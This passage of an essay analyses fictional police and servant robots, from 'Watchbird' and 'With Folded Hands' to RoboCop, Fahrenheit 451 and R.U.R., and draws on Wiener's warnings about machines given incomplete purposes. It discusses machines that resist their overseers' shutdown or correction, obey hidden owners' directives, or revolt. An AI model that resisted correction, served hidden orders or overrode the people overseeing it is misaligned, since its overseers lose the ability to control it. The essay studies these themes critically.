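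Polchik and Brillo disagree almost at once. In Writing Atlas' plot summary of *Brillo*, a barman who sometimes gives Polchik information offers him a bottle of liquor, which Brillo treats as a bribe. They then arrest a man for beating his wife. Brillo has recorded everything, but Polchik lets the man off with a warning. When Polchik tries to arrest a known car thief, Brillo stops him because the man is not stealing a car at that moment.

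Later, Polchik sees a car full of long-haired young people weaving slightly on the road. He assumes they have taken drugs, orders them out and makes them empty their pockets. Brillo objects that he has no probable cause, the reasonable grounds for suspicion that American law requires. When a small bottle falls from a purse, Brillo tests the contents and finds allergy medicine. The robot lets the group go before Polchik can search the car. The car later crashes, killing a pedestrian and three of the passengers.

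The crash partly supports Polchik's instincts, since he was an experienced officer and had noticed that something was wrong with the driving. But he suspected drugs because of the passengers' hair, and nobody knows whether a search would have prevented the accident. He had also just used his discretion to send a violent man home to his wife. Bova and Ellison give the robot the stronger case in that exchange, and perhaps in the one about the liquor.

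It is also hard to say exactly how Brillo's instructions are wrong. Legislators write laws assuming that officers will overlook some offences, so a robot that enforces every line is stricter than they expected. But the rule against groundless searches exists to restrain officers like Polchik. When Brillo enforces it, the robot does what the people who made it wanted, even though Polchik would like an exception.

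*Brillo, Put Him Down* recommends a story with a nearly identical theme, Harry Harrison's "Arm of the Law" (1958). Harrison sends a police robot to a town on Mars where a gangster controls the police. The robot enforces the law as written, which improves the town. Literal enforcement seems to do the most good where officers can be bribed to ignore crimes.

The captain in "Brillo" refuses to accept any more robots, saying that police work is too complicated for them to understand. He also tells Polchik that he will be fired if he makes another mistake. The robot has nearly ended Polchik's career without touching him, by telling the truth about the bottle. It does no worse damage partly because it works beside an officer who can argue with it and under a captain who can send it away.

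### Guarding men from harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in an American-looking town on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, drives through a stop light and finds that a humanoid has taken over from the traffic police. It tells him that the humanoids' function is not to punish anyone, and that there will be no need for a police force once they supervise everybody completely.

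The humanoids are as polite as they promise to be. They cook, rebuild houses overnight and give music lessons. They also take away Underhill's tools and his son's darts, and explain that wooden building blocks are too hard and might cause splinters. He can no longer open his own doors. When people remain unhappy, the humanoids operate on their brains.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to be the inventor. His research had led to a war that destroyed most of the life on his planet. He wanted robots that nobody could use for war or crime, so he built their central brain to protect the directive from all human interference. He thought it had worked until a stranger broke into his office and tried to shoot him. The humanoids seized the man and altered his brain, and he woke up smiling. Sledge went to find out why anyone would hate them, and saw people sitting idle because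 every worthwhile activity was dangerous or something the humanoids did better.

He tried to change the directive. The humanoids overpowered him and sent him into exile, because he had become as dangerous to the directive as anyone else. At the end of the story his last weapon against them fails, and they operate on him too. He wakes up cheerful, convinced that he only imagined inventing them.

William H. Stoddard's appreciation of Williamson's story places it in a long conversation among science fiction writers, at a time when readers already knew benevolent robots. Williamson keeps the robots benevolent but makes them unbearable. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* observes that Asimov's Three Laws cover much the same basic points as the Prime Directive, so the humanoids can't be dismissed as robots built without safeguards.

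### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described the general problem in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He points to programs that learned to play draughts (checkers) and could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

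Wiener illustrates literal obedience with two stories about magic. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener adds a modern case, in which the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and it fills his warehouses with bottles he cannot sell. He is bankrupt by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

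Wiener thinks it is dangerous for people to give a machine an incomplete account of what they want when it may act too fast, or too irrevocably, for them to intervene. If they can't intervene, he warns, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

This fits "Watchbird" almost exactly. The birds' definition of murder only approximates the real one, but it works in every case while they are dealing with people like Dinelli. "Brillo" fits only partly, because the robot's handlers can still step in even if its instructions are incomplete.

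"With Folded Hands" fits less obviously, because the humanoids are not in a hurry. They leave forms for Underhill to sign and keep asking him politely. Another of Wiener's comparisons is more useful here, to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but fall over because they cannot feel where their limbs are. People in charge of a machine can be in the same position if nobody tells them what it is doing. Sledge spent years beside the central brain, designing power plants for it, before he learned from a man with a gun that something was wrong. By then he could no longer change the brain.

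### Whether exceptions would have helped

Macintyre's proposal deserves a better test than the story gives it. If he had changed the definition to protect only human beings, the slaughterhouse worker, the farmer and the fisherman could have kept working, and nobody would have starved. The technicians could also have switched the watchbirds off, because a watchbird is not human. Changing one word would have prevented most of the disaster, and Macintyre could have thought of it without a complete theory of murder.

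The execution and the surgery would still be a problem, so he might specify that the violence has to be unlawful. A watchbird would then need to know whether a court had really passed sentence, and whether the man with the knife was a surgeon. Self-defence would be harder still. If the grocer had also had a gun and had been about to fire first, whether that would be murder would depend on what he believed about Dinelli and how reasonable the belief was. The watchbird has less than a second to decide this, while a court might take weeks.

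Exceptions would therefore have covered the cases that look most absurd in the story but missed many that matter most in police work. Wiener described a similar difficulty in his last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he says that fighting evil is fairly easy when friends and enemies stand in two clear lines, but much harder when people must ask in every situation who the enemy is and must put the right questions to an inexorable machine in advance.

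An exception also has to take priority over the purpose it limits. Sledge had written an exception for himself that barred the humanoids from touching him, entering any place where he was, or interfering with his freedom of action unless he asked them to. They obeyed it for years, and even let him go after capturing his ship. But when he tried to reach the controls of the central brain, where the exception could have helped everyone else, they ignored it because protecting the directive came first.

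The makers of the watchbirds had time to correct their mistake. The slaughterhouse incident showed them what was wrong with the definition while the birds were still returning every week. If Gelsen had recalled them that morning, Macintyre could have fitted his restricting circuit, and the next unexpected victim would have led to another correction. Some people would have been hurt, but engineers improve most machines this way. This approach depends on an override that keeps working while the machine learns. The manufacturers could also have left out the learning circuits and accepted that the birds would miss about thirty per cent of murders, which seemed terrible until the famine.

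### Whether the watchbirds were still obeying

Macintyre would say that the watchbirds were following orders even when they kept rewriting their own definitions. Their purpose was to stop all murders, but some murderers showed no signs, so the birds had to search for new definitions. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance similarly argues that the birds lack the intelligence to go against their programming and can only expand its limits.

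Literal obedience explains the fish but not the car. A fish is a living organism, and anyone who read the definition carefully could have predicted the fisherman's telephone call. But none of the five conditions implies that a running engine is alive, and a literal-minded servant with orders to protect living things would let the driver switch it off. The watchbirds have made a mistake of fact, more like failing to see that Kinney has dropped his pistol. By the time they are defending radios, the story is partly about an accident, although the missing definition made that accident likely.

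The watchbirds are also inconsistent. Once they count as living organisms, a watchbird that electrocutes a farmer is committing murder by its own definition, and the others ought to stop it, but none of them tries. The permission to kill murderers may cover the killing, although it was meant for cases like Greco's.

The humanoids take the "guard men from harm" part of their slogan literally and let it override the word "obey", though nothing in the wording gives it priority. Tangent Online's *Dimension X*, a piece on the radio version of the story, says that they take their programming and their slogan much too seriously, but this is true only of the part about guarding men. When Underhill orders a humanoid out of his house, it replies that his wife has accepted the demonstration and that it cannot leave unless she asks. Later it would not leave for her either.

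In both stories, the machine disobeys the people in front of it because it follows a rule that somebody built into it years before. Wiener expected something like this from any really capable servant. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A watchbird is hardly intelligent, but it can learn, and that is enough for it to classify the engineer with his hand on the switch as a murderer.

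## The machine obeys someone else

A robot that disobeys the officers beside it may be following an order from someone they cannot see, such as the company that owns it, a programmer who left years ago, or a criminal who has hacked its software. The officers call it rogue, but whoever gave the order would say it works well. These stories depend on the same robot having handlers who want different things.

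The first argument for this account is that other people have more access to a police robot's orders than the officer who takes it on patrol. The officer can give it new orders but usually cannot read the ones it already has. The people who wrote its software, or who repair it, can read those orders and add to them.

Hidden orders also explain some of the robots' targets better than a malfunction does. ED-209 shoots Kinney because he happens to be standing in front of it, but the hound in *Fahrenheit 451* growls at a fireman who is hiding books, and RoboCop can arrest anybody in Detroit except the senior executives of one company. A random fault would be unlikely to produce such selective behavior, so a detective would ask who benefits from it.

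Nor does the machine need any motive of its own, because its obedience is enough.

### RoboCop's fourth directive

After Bob Morton's team rebuilds the murdered officer Alex Murphy as RoboCop, Morton has him recite his directives: serve the public trust, protect the innocent, and uphold the law. The contents of a fourth directive are classified. Booker (2019) writes in *ROBOCOP (Director Paul Verhoeven, 1987)* that it exists because Dick Jones, Morton's rival at OCP, insisted on it.

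RoboCop first hears about Jones's part in Detroit's crime from Clarence Boddicker, the gang leader who killed Murphy. RoboCop breaks into a cocaine factory and beats Boddicker badly. Boddicker shouts that he works for Jones, that OCP runs the police, and that RoboCop is a policeman, so he expects to be let go. RoboCop agrees that he is a policeman, but he has to uphold the law, so he arrests Boddicker. When RoboCop goes after Jones, he discovers that Boddicker was right about the chain of command.

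RoboCop enters Jones's office and charges him with aiding and abetting a known felon. Before RoboCop can complete the arrest, his body starts to shut down. Jones explains that this happens whenever RoboCop tries to arrest a senior officer of OCP. Filmsite quotes him as adding that "we can't very well have our products turning against us, can we?" Jones feels so safe that he admits he ordered Morton's murder.

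RoboCop freezes exactly as Jones intended, though anyone watching would probably have reported a malfunction. Jones then sends an ED-209 to destroy him. When it fails, a police team opens fire on RoboCop in the car park on OCP's orders. Those officers have no programmed directives, so people can obey a hidden owner too. Anne Lewis, who was Murphy's partner, disobeys and gets him out.

### How Jones loses his protection

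At the end of the film, RoboCop interrupts an OCP board meeting to announce that Jones is wanted for murder. He explains that his program will not let him act against an officer of the company, then plays a recording of Jones's confession. The fourth directive prevents RoboCop from arresting an executive but not from recording one, and Jones had confessed because he trusted the directive, his own safeguard, to protect him.

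RoboCop still cannot touch Jones after the confession. Jones grabs a gun, takes the Old Man hostage and demands a helicopter. RoboCop cannot act even to protect the Old Man, so the hidden directive evidently outranks the other three. The Old Man then fires Jones, which means Jones is no longer an officer of OCP, and RoboCop shoots him, sending him through the window.

Jones remains protected after a murder, a confession and a hostage-taking, and becomes open to arrest only when he loses his job. The directive protects people based on their position in the company, so OCP's chairman can decide whom the police may arrest by deciding whom to employ.

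Some critics see a rebellion in this ending. *In the detritus of hi-technology* (Best, 1989), an essay in the film journal *Jump Cut*, calls RoboCop a postmodern Frankenstein who cleverly overrides his programming to kill both Boddicker and Jones. The essay is wrong about Jones. RoboCop may be clever to confront Jones in front of someone who can dismiss him, but he shoots only after the dismissal.

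Best's argument is stronger for Boddicker's death. In *Murphy's law, Robocop's body, and capitalism's work*, from the same issue, Codell (1989) also thinks RoboCop overcomes the programming that stopped him at the factory. Boddicker is attacking RoboCop with a metal bar when RoboCop kills him, so a lawyer could argue self-defence. But RoboCop has already told Boddicker that he is not arresting him any more. If Codell and Best are right, RoboCop can set aside his duty to the law when he is angry enough, but not his duty to OCP's executives.

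In the 2014 remake, the head of the company wears a wristband that should make RoboCop unable to shoot him, but Murphy overcomes it by force of will. This ending is more comforting than the original, in which Murphy needs the owner's permission, because it suggests that a decent man inside the machine can refuse his owner's orders.

### Who commands a private police force

The three public directives imply that RoboCop works for the people of Detroit. He does, except that a secret fourth directive stops him from arresting OCP executives. Residents who see him catch robbers have no reason to suspect this exception, so they can't object to it. If the city had known about the fourth directive, it could have refused the robot or kept human officers available to arrest executives.

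The arrangement would fail if the Old Man were the murderer, because he is unlikely to fire himself. In *RoboCop 3* (1993), according to Fandom's RoboCop wiki, the directive reads "Never Oppose An OCP Officer", which forbids much more than arresting one. RoboCop cannot fight back when the head of the company's private army attacks him and Lewis, and Lewis is mortally wounded. OCP's control over him depends on who repairs him, and it ends when one of the scientists who created him later joins the resistance and deletes the directive.

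Critics have mostly read the first film as a satire of corporate power. Sweedler, in *Class warfare in the RoboCop films*, calls it a sharp critique of neoliberalism, by which he means turning public services into opportunities for private profit. OCP has cut the police workforce, which is partly why Murphy and Lewis get no backup on the day he dies. Sweedler and Booker both argue that the company sends suitable officers to a dangerous precinct because it needs a dead one. When a colleague asks when work on RoboCop can begin, Morton answers, "As soon as some schmuck volunteers," and the film cuts to Murphy. Murphy had signed a release form when he joined the force, Codell notes, so the company had a claim on his body before it put any machinery into it.

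Jones tells the board that "good business is where you find it." Boddicker repeats the line when Jones offers him control of drugs, gambling and prostitution among the workers who will build Delta City. Booker concludes that Jones and OCP instigated the crime wave that the robots are supposed to end, probably without the Old Man's knowledge. If so, the executive with secret power over the police also employs the criminals the police are chasing.

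The human officers can at least go on strike, and by the end almost all of them have. Sweedler observes that RoboCop can't join them because he is OCP's product, not its employee. A company that replaces its police with machines gets rid of both strikes and officers who might refuse an improper order.

The critics disagree about how far the satire goes. Best thinks the film makes one of the strongest cases against monopoly capitalism that Hollywood has produced, then spoils it by blaming Jones. The Old Man is left as a reasonable capitalist whose deputy deceived him, and nobody questions his position. Codell also finds that the ending restores the corporate order, with Murphy still working for the company. Booker is more generous, and thinks viewers can easily infer that Jones and Morton are villains because OCP rewards ambition and backstabbing. Jon Davison, the film's producer, called it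 "fascism for liberals". Sweedler prefers "anti-capitalism for conservatives", because the trailers advertised car chases and explosions with no hint of the politics.

Best and Codell are right about what happens on screen. The Old Man compliments RoboCop on his shooting and asks his name, but nobody mentions removing the fourth directive. RoboCop therefore still can't act against an executive who commits murder unless someone fires that executive first. Booker's point is roughly that an attentive viewer may notice this and be less happy with the ending than the Old Man is.

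Public ownership would not solve the problem by itself. A city could buy its own robots and have a programmer add a secret rule against arresting the mayor. A private company can hide such a rule more easily, since it can treat the design as a trade secret, but residents would be no better off if the city hid one.

### The hound in the firehouse

Decades before *RoboCop*, *Fahrenheit 451* (Bradbury, 1953) described fairly precisely how someone could turn a police machine against one of its handlers. The mechanical hound hunts by smell. The firemen set it to a combination of chemicals, such as amino acids, sulphur and butterfat, and it chases whatever matches, then injects its prey with morphine or procaine through a four-inch needle. On dull nights the men let rats, chickens and cats loose in the firehouse and bet on which the hound will catch first.

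The firemen's own chemical balances are in a master file downstairs. When the hound growls at Montag, he works out that somebody could have entered part of his combination, enough to make it threaten him but not attack. It has already threatened him twice in the past month. He has something hidden behind the ventilator grille at home and wonders whether anybody at the firehouse knows.

Captain Beatty tells Montag that the hound "doesn't like or dislike. It just 'functions.'" It follows "a trajectory we decide for it". Beatty presumably means to reassure him, but if the hound does only what the firemen decide, its growling at Montag suggests that one of them has decided something about him. The only other explanation is a fault, which Beatty leaves to the technicians. He then asks whether Montag has a guilty conscience, and starts to laugh.

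Montag also wonders whether the hound is coming alive. CliffsNotes' *Summary and Analysis Part 1* says that he fears it can sense his growing unhappiness and somehow knows about the books. A hound that could do this would be much stranger than the machine Beatty describes, and Montag's own chemical theory makes that explanation unnecessary.

A few days later, somebody at the firehouse mentions a fireman in Seattle who set a hound to his own chemical complex and let it loose. The speaker assumes it was suicide. Bradbury says no more about the incident, but a colleague with access to the file could have entered the same numbers, and the body would have looked no different.

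Beatty later admits that he sent the hound to Montag's house as a warning. Argentine (2017) identifies Beatty as the sender in *Part 3 pages 107-111*, a set of notes for a school class. The admission makes Beatty the obvious suspect for the growling too, although he never confesses to that. Montag kills him with a flame-thrower and burns the hound when it attacks.

The police then bring in a new hound to hunt Montag, and television broadcasts the chase. He escapes by floating down the river. The authorities do not want to disappoint the audience, so they let the hound kill a man out for a walk, and the broadcast identifies him as Montag. The hound has given its controllers the ending they needed, though a viewer who knew the truth might think it had made a mistake.

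### A criminal's circuits and a dead man's software

Michael Crichton returned to dangerous robots in *Runaway* (1984), eleven years after *Westworld*. The police in this film have a special squad for "runaways", robots that have malfunctioned and become dangerous. When a household robot kills a family, Sergeant Jack Ramsay, who has spent years dealing with runaways, finds circuits inside it that override its safety features and direct it to attack people, so the deaths were murder rather than the result of a malfunction.

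The circuits lead him to Charles Luther, a scientist who worked for a defence contractor. Luther developed a program that lets a robot tell one human being from another, killed his fellow researchers, and tried to sell it on the black market. Most of the robots in the film are not police robots, but the police have to tell a fault from a hijacking. They can do so because Luther's method leaves circuits in the robot that do not belong there, and anyone who opens it can see them. Luther needs the master templates to make more of these circuits.

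Luther also gets into the police's computers and uses them to find Ramsay's son. In the final confrontation, at an unfinished skyscraper, he has small spider-like robots waiting at the bottom of the lift to kill whoever comes down. After a fight with Ramsay, Luther comes down first, and the robots inject him with acid because his order makes no exception for him. Sledge, the inventor in "With Folded Hands", included such an exception for himself.

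In the Japanese animated film *Patlabor: The Movie* (1989), sabotaged software sends robots out of control, and the saboteur is dead before the trouble starts. The robots, called Labors, are giant machines with human operators aboard, and the police use them too. According to Moria Reviews' *Patlabor*, several Labors from a huge landfill project in Tokyo Harbour rampage through the city, and two police officers discover that all of them have a new operating system from Shinohara Industries. All the Anime's *Patlabor the Movie* adds that some switch themselves back on when their operators want them off. A Labor is normally controlled by the person inside it and becomes autonomous only when the sabotage takes that control away.

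Ganriki's *Patlabor the Movie* points out that the manufacturer's new system seems at first to be a straightforward culprit. Then the police learn that its programmer, Eiichi Hoba, built the sabotage into it and later killed himself. Since they cannot question him or make him stop it, they have to work out his plan from the code and the places where he lived. Meanwhile, a typhoon is approaching that will set off all the Labors around Tokyo Bay at once.

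The typhoon could trigger the code, which responds to the sound of wind against tall structures. The police therefore decide to demolish the Ark, the enormous platform at the centre of the landfill project. During the operation, the sabotaged system takes over one of the force's new Labors with an officer inside, and the Labor attacks her colleagues. The officer hasn't betrayed anybody, and neither has the machine in any ordinary sense, because it is doing what Hoba designed it to do.

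TV Tropes also blames Shinohara, the company that sold the system Hoba had sabotaged. Shinohara was reportedly a distant third in its industry and in a hurry to catch up, so it put the system into thousands of heavy machines without having anyone review the code, which included a pack of encrypted files.

### The criminal's brain in *RoboCop 2*

In *RoboCop 2* (1990), OCP tries to repeat its success with Murphy using other dead policemen, but the prototypes fail. One shoots the technicians near it and then itself, and another tears off its own helmet and dies. Obedience hardly explains these deaths, because no hidden person wants them. The men inside cannot bear what the company has done to them, and Murphy seems to have survived the process partly because of his unusually strong sense of duty.

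Juliette Faxx, the psychologist in charge, concludes that she needs someone who would enjoy the power of the new body. She chooses Cain, a drug lord and cult leader, and has his brain put into a much larger and more heavily armed robot. She plans to control him through his addiction to Nuke, the drug he used to sell. She is relying on his craving to make a dangerous machine dependent on its owner, as RoboCop's directives do.

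But anyone with Nuke can use the method of control Faxx chose, whether or not they know what they are doing. When the Old Man holds up a container of the drug at a public presentation, Cain loses control and starts killing people. Lewis later distracts him with a vial of it long enough for RoboCop to pull out Cain's brain and smash it.

Cain therefore fits the account only for a while. He works for OCP as long as it suits him or his addiction leaves him no choice, but his own aims are worse than the company's. Booker notes that OCP afterwards shifts the blame for the damage onto Faxx.

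### When nobody can find the culprit

The hidden-orders explanation has an advantage over Jones's talk of a glitch, because a hidden order can be traced to a person who chose to give it. A human can then be held responsible even when no human was in the room.

Blaming one culprit can also let too many people off, because the audience may stop asking who else was involved. Faxx deserves blame for choosing Cain, but somebody at OCP approved a robot with a murderer's brain, and somebody invited the public to see it. Best similarly complains that in *RoboCop*, Jones's death punishes one man and leaves the company in charge of the police.

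The account also tends to overstate how much control the culprit has. *Inner screens and cybernetic battlefields* (2015), an article on the *RoboCop* remake in the journal *Cultural Politics*, criticises the film for sustaining the myth that technology is perfectly under human control. The criticism applies to any story in which a machine becomes safe as soon as the right person gives the orders. Even people with secret access can lose control of their machines. Luther dies among his own robots, and Faxx cannot control Cain.

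More seriously, the culprit may be impossible to find. In *Patlabor*, sensors on the Ark indicate that somebody with Hoba's identification tag is still aboard. An officer goes up and finds a room full of birds, one of which is wearing the tag. In *Fahrenheit 451*, Beatty probably set the hound to growl at Montag, but there are several men in the firehouse and they all have access to the master file.

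In "Metalhead", a 2017 episode of *Black Mirror*, three people break into a warehouse, and a four-legged security robot kills two of them and hunts the third, Bella, across empty country. Neither she nor the audience learns who sent it, or whether anyone is still in charge of it. Charlie Brooker, who wrote the episode, has said that an early draft showed a man operating the robot from his home. That scene would have made the episode a story about a person using a remote-controlled weapon. In the finished version, the robot might be following the last order of an owner who died years ago.

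Someone who favours the hidden-order account can answer that somebody must still have set the robot, whether or not Bella finds out. That is probably true, but it doesn't help her, because she would have to stop the robot in the same way if it were broken. The account helps a victim or the police only if they can trace the order. RoboCop's memory makes that possible, and it ruins Jones. The firehouse keeps a file on the chemistry of every fireman, but Bradbury mentions no record of who has used it to set the hound.

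In Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011), the hidden commander is Archos, an artificial intelligence that is spreading through networked machines and preparing a war against humanity. In an early chapter, an American soldier testifies to a congressional hearing about a patrol robot in Afghanistan that began killing people. Archos controlled the robot, but nobody at the hearing knows Archos exists. An investigator who looked for a human behind Archos would find only the professor who created it, whom Archos has already killed.

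## The machine revolts against its masters

Archos killed the professor who created it because he was an obstacle to its own plan, not because of an order or a malfunction. The most persuasive stories of revolt also give the machine a grievance, usually that people have forced it to work or fight for them and will destroy it if it refuses.

### How the robots in *R.U.R.* got their guns

The first characters called "robots" have this grievance. *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) is set on an island where a company manufactures workers from a substance that behaves like living matter. They look human and cost a hundred and fifty dollars each, including clothes. The general manager, Harry Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that they have no soul. When she refuses to believe that his typist, Sulla, is a robot, he offers to have Sulla cut open to prove it, and says that "you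 can't kill machines."

These robots sweep streets, lay bricks and keep accounts for three-quarters of a cent an hour, and they are not designed for police work. Ten years later Helena, now married to Domin, reminds him how the robots got guns. Workers in America had risen against the robots and smashed them, so people gave the robots firearms to use against the workers. Then governments turned robots into soldiers, and there were many wars. Domin calls all this "passing troubles". So the robots' first armed job was something like riot control, done on human orders.

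Helena's servant reads to her from week-old newspapers. In one occupied territory, robot soldiers have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, and Helena supposes that their commander told them to. In Madrid, robot infantry has fired on a crowd during a rebellion, killing or wounding nine thousand people. These robots are not rogue machines, since their commanders apparently wanted the killing. But the papers also report that robot workmen, sailors and soldiers have founded an organisation at Le Havre.

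The mail boat reaches the island carrying only bales of leaflets printed with the organisation's manifesto. The managers have been drinking to the boat's arrival because they think its punctuality means the revolt has failed. The manifesto proclaims man an enemy and "an outlaw in the universe", and orders robots everywhere to kill every man and woman, spare the factories and railways, and go back to work. Domin asks who taught the robots these phrases. One possible answer is the governments that had been sending robots to shoot rebels.

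When the robots have surrounded the house, Dr Gall, the company's physiologist, says it was criminal of Europe to teach them to fight. Alquist, the company's builder, answers that it was a crime to make them. The robots' training explains how they could win, but not why they wanted to.

### What Radius wants

The robots' leader is Radius, who used to look after Helena's library. He first draws attention by smashing statues, and the household assumes he has Robot's Cramp, the factory's name for a fit in which a robot throws down whatever it is holding, stands still and gnashes its teeth. Domin considers it a manufacturing flaw, while Helena has wondered whether it might be a sort of revolt. The question is never settled, because the company sends every robot that has a fit to the stamping mill to be ground up.

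Before deciding, Gall pricks Radius with a needle, tells him that the mill will be terribly painful, and listens to his heart, which flutters like a frightened person's. Gall says this was not the usual attack but "stubbornness, anger or revolt", and he can't tell which. The technicians in *Westworld* face the same uncertainty about the android that refuses a guest, and they never get as far as examining it.

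Radius tells Helena that he won't work for her, that robots can do everything while people only give orders, and that he doesn't want a master. Any slave might demand to be free of a master, but Radius also says that he wants to be master over people, and this ambition makes him much less sympathetic. Helena still writes a note that saves him from the mill.

Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, uses the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave to connect Radius's two demands, to have no master and to be lord of humans. In that account, two people fight because each wants the other to acknowledge him, and the one who is prepared to risk death becomes the master. Radius seems prepared, since he twice tells Helena to send him to the mill. But a master needs someone alive to acknowledge him, and Radius has his followers kill almost everybody who could. Kinyon also notes a detail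 lost in English. Czech speakers can leave out the word "I", and Radius does so when he says he wants no master but not when he says he wants to be lord of humans.

A year after the massacre, the robots are dying out. Helena had burned the formula for making them, hoping to close the factory, and the robots can't work it out. A committee of robots comes to Alquist, whom they spared because he works with his hands. He asks why they destroyed mankind. In David Wyllie's translation, which is fuller than the 1923 version, Čapek has one robot reply, "You gave us weapons. We had to become the masters." Another says they wanted to be like people. Damon, the head of the robot government, tells Alquist to read the history books and says that being like people means killing and dominating.

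The 1923 English version cuts Damon, gives some of his lines to Radius, and drops the remark about weapons. The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* quotes a version in which Radius says that mankind "gave us too little life. We wanted more life." The rebels therefore differ somewhat between English editions. The weapons and the history books make the revolt sound like something the robots learned from their employers, whereas wanting more life is their own grievance.

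### How many of them are rebelling

During the siege, Gall confesses that he secretly altered some of the robots, mainly by raising what he calls their irritability. Helena had asked him to give them souls because she thought robots who were a little more human couldn't hate people, but Domin tells her that nobody can hate man more than man.

Busman, the business manager, asks how many robots Gall altered. The answer is a few hundred, about one in a million, and Busman concludes that the alterations made no difference. He blames the number of robots, which the company kept increasing because customers kept ordering them. He says a revolt was bound to happen once robots were stronger than people.

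He dismisses the few hundred too quickly. The manifesto is a list of orders, "to be carried out as soon as received", and ordinary robots have always carried out orders. Most of them may be obeying Radius as they obeyed the generals. If so, only the leaders are in revolt, and the rest belong with the machines that obey someone else.

The fuller version of the last act makes this harder to believe. Several members of the committee tell Alquist that they used to be machines, but that pain and horror have given them a soul, and that they have thoughts that are not their own. Gall had been fitting robots with pain nerves since the first act, so that they would stop damaging themselves at work. If the committee is right, the nerves that the company added to save on repairs also made its robots able to resent their treatment.

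### Call-Me-Kenneth

The *Judge Dredd* strip took up the same subject within a few months of its launch. In "Robot Wars", which ran in the comic *2000 AD* in 1977, robots do nearly all the work in Mega-City One. A carpenter robot who introduces himself as Call-Me-Kenneth has killed fourteen people. According to Postcards of Pop Culture's *Robot Wars Part 2*, a fan's guide to the 7 May episode, Dredd asks the Grand Judge to have every high-grade robot destroyed. The Grand Judge refuses because the citizens "would never agree to work more than a ten hour week", and Dredd resigns.

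Meanwhile, engineers are repairing Call-Me-Kenneth on live television. The doctor in charge finds a short circuit that had disabled the robot's protocols against harming humans. Then his assistant drops a soldering lance into the robot's machinery, and the robot wakes up, murders the doctor and calls on other robots to rise. Some walk out of their workplaces and others kill their owners. The Grand Judge declares war on the robots, roughly as Dredd had wanted that morning, and Dredd comes back to lead the judges.

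The short circuit explains how Call-Me-Kenneth was able to kill, but not why he made a speech. The robots watching at home had not been short-circuited, so their protocols should have held. Their response makes most sense if they already had a grievance against their owners, and the Grand Judge's remark about the ten-hour week suggests what it was.

Readers usually remember that Dredd was right about the danger, but he had proposed destroying a whole class of robots for what one had done, when most of them worked without trouble. Any robot that heard about the proposal would have had a strong reason to join the revolt. Some robots stay loyal, however. Walter, a servant robot with a speech impediment, helps Dredd defeat Call-Me-Kenneth, who treats his own followers brutally. The city rewards Walter with his freedom, and he uses it to become Dredd's housekeeper. The story makes this a joke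 at Walter's expense, and the joke also treats the judges rather leniently. Dredd's distrust of robots lasts, and fifteen years later he opposes the robot judges of "Mechanismo".

### Police androids that nobody wants back

In the American television series *Almost Human* (2013–2014), police robots have a grievance but mostly don't act on it. The series is set in 2048, when every human detective has to work with an android. John Kennex lost a leg and his partner in an ambush, and he blames the androids' cold logic because one of them left his wounded partner to die. After he pushes his newly assigned android out of a moving car, his superiors pair him with Dorian, an android from an older line that the force had withdrawn from service.

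Dorian's designer gave the line a "synthetic soul", a program meant to make the androids as human as possible. They became human enough that some had emotional breakdowns, and the police replaced them with models that feel nothing. Dorian was about to leave for a job in the space programme when Kennex needed a partner. In a later episode he meets another android of his model who does maintenance in a hospital and very much wants to be a policeman again.

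These androids lost their jobs because of the feelings their designer gave them. Dorian objects to the word "synthetic" and sometimes loses his temper, but he remains a loyal officer. A different model by the same designer, a combat android, carried out the massacre of police and civilians that took place before the series begins. When she returns, she turns out to be serving the designer, so even she is following hidden orders more than revolting. The network cancelled the series after thirteen episodes, so the writers never had to decide whether Dorian would lose patience.

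### Robots as artificial slaves

Several scholars have argued that stories like these are really about slavery. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction links this idea to the origin of the word "robot" in compulsory labour, and adds that the play R.U.R. comments on class, race and social revolution. The theme of race is easy to miss in English because the 1923 version has "International" where Kinyon's translation of the robots' manifesto has "first racial organization".

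Kevin LaGrandeur's *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013) traces the idea to well before Čapek. Aristotle had speculated that self-moving tools, like the tripods that the god Hephaestus makes in Homer, could replace slaves. LaGrandeur follows this thought through golems, talking brass heads and the spirits that serve Shakespeare's Prospero. In his reading, the power an artificial servant gives its maker also makes it dangerous, because the maker comes to depend on something stronger than he is.

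Despina Kakoudaki's *Anatomy of a Robot* (2014) focuses more on what the audience gets out of the story. A robot enters the world as an adult with a job, so nobody has to capture it or break its will, as slave traders did with people. The audience can therefore enjoy the idea of a perfect servant without thinking about that violence until the robot rebels. Gregory Hampton, in *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015), compares robots with the enslaved people of the American South. He worries that people who look forward to mechanical servants are learning to think like slaveholders.

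Together these readings explain a mixture of fear and guilt that the other explanations leave out. Masters fear servants who are stronger or more numerous than they are, and if they also suspect that the servants have been wronged, they expect revenge. Asimov's "Frankenstein complex" covers the fear but not the guilt. An audience that feels guilty can fear Radius and still think Domin deserved what happened to him.

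The history of slavery also fits *R.U.R.* closely. Slave states in the American South restricted access to guns, and several made it a crime to teach slaves to read. In the play, governments arm the robots, and Helena puts Radius in a library so he can read everything. Domin also responds to the revolt with a familiar tactic. He plans to open a factory in every country, make robots of different colours and languages, and stir up hatred among them so that they never again unite against people.

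Reading the machine as a slave is too broad, because it fits almost any machine that works without pay. Even the robots in *Chopping Mall* can count, though they show no sign of a grievance. The comparison is more useful for stories in which a machine refuses to serve, or at least says that it would like to refuse.

### Murderbot and the governor module

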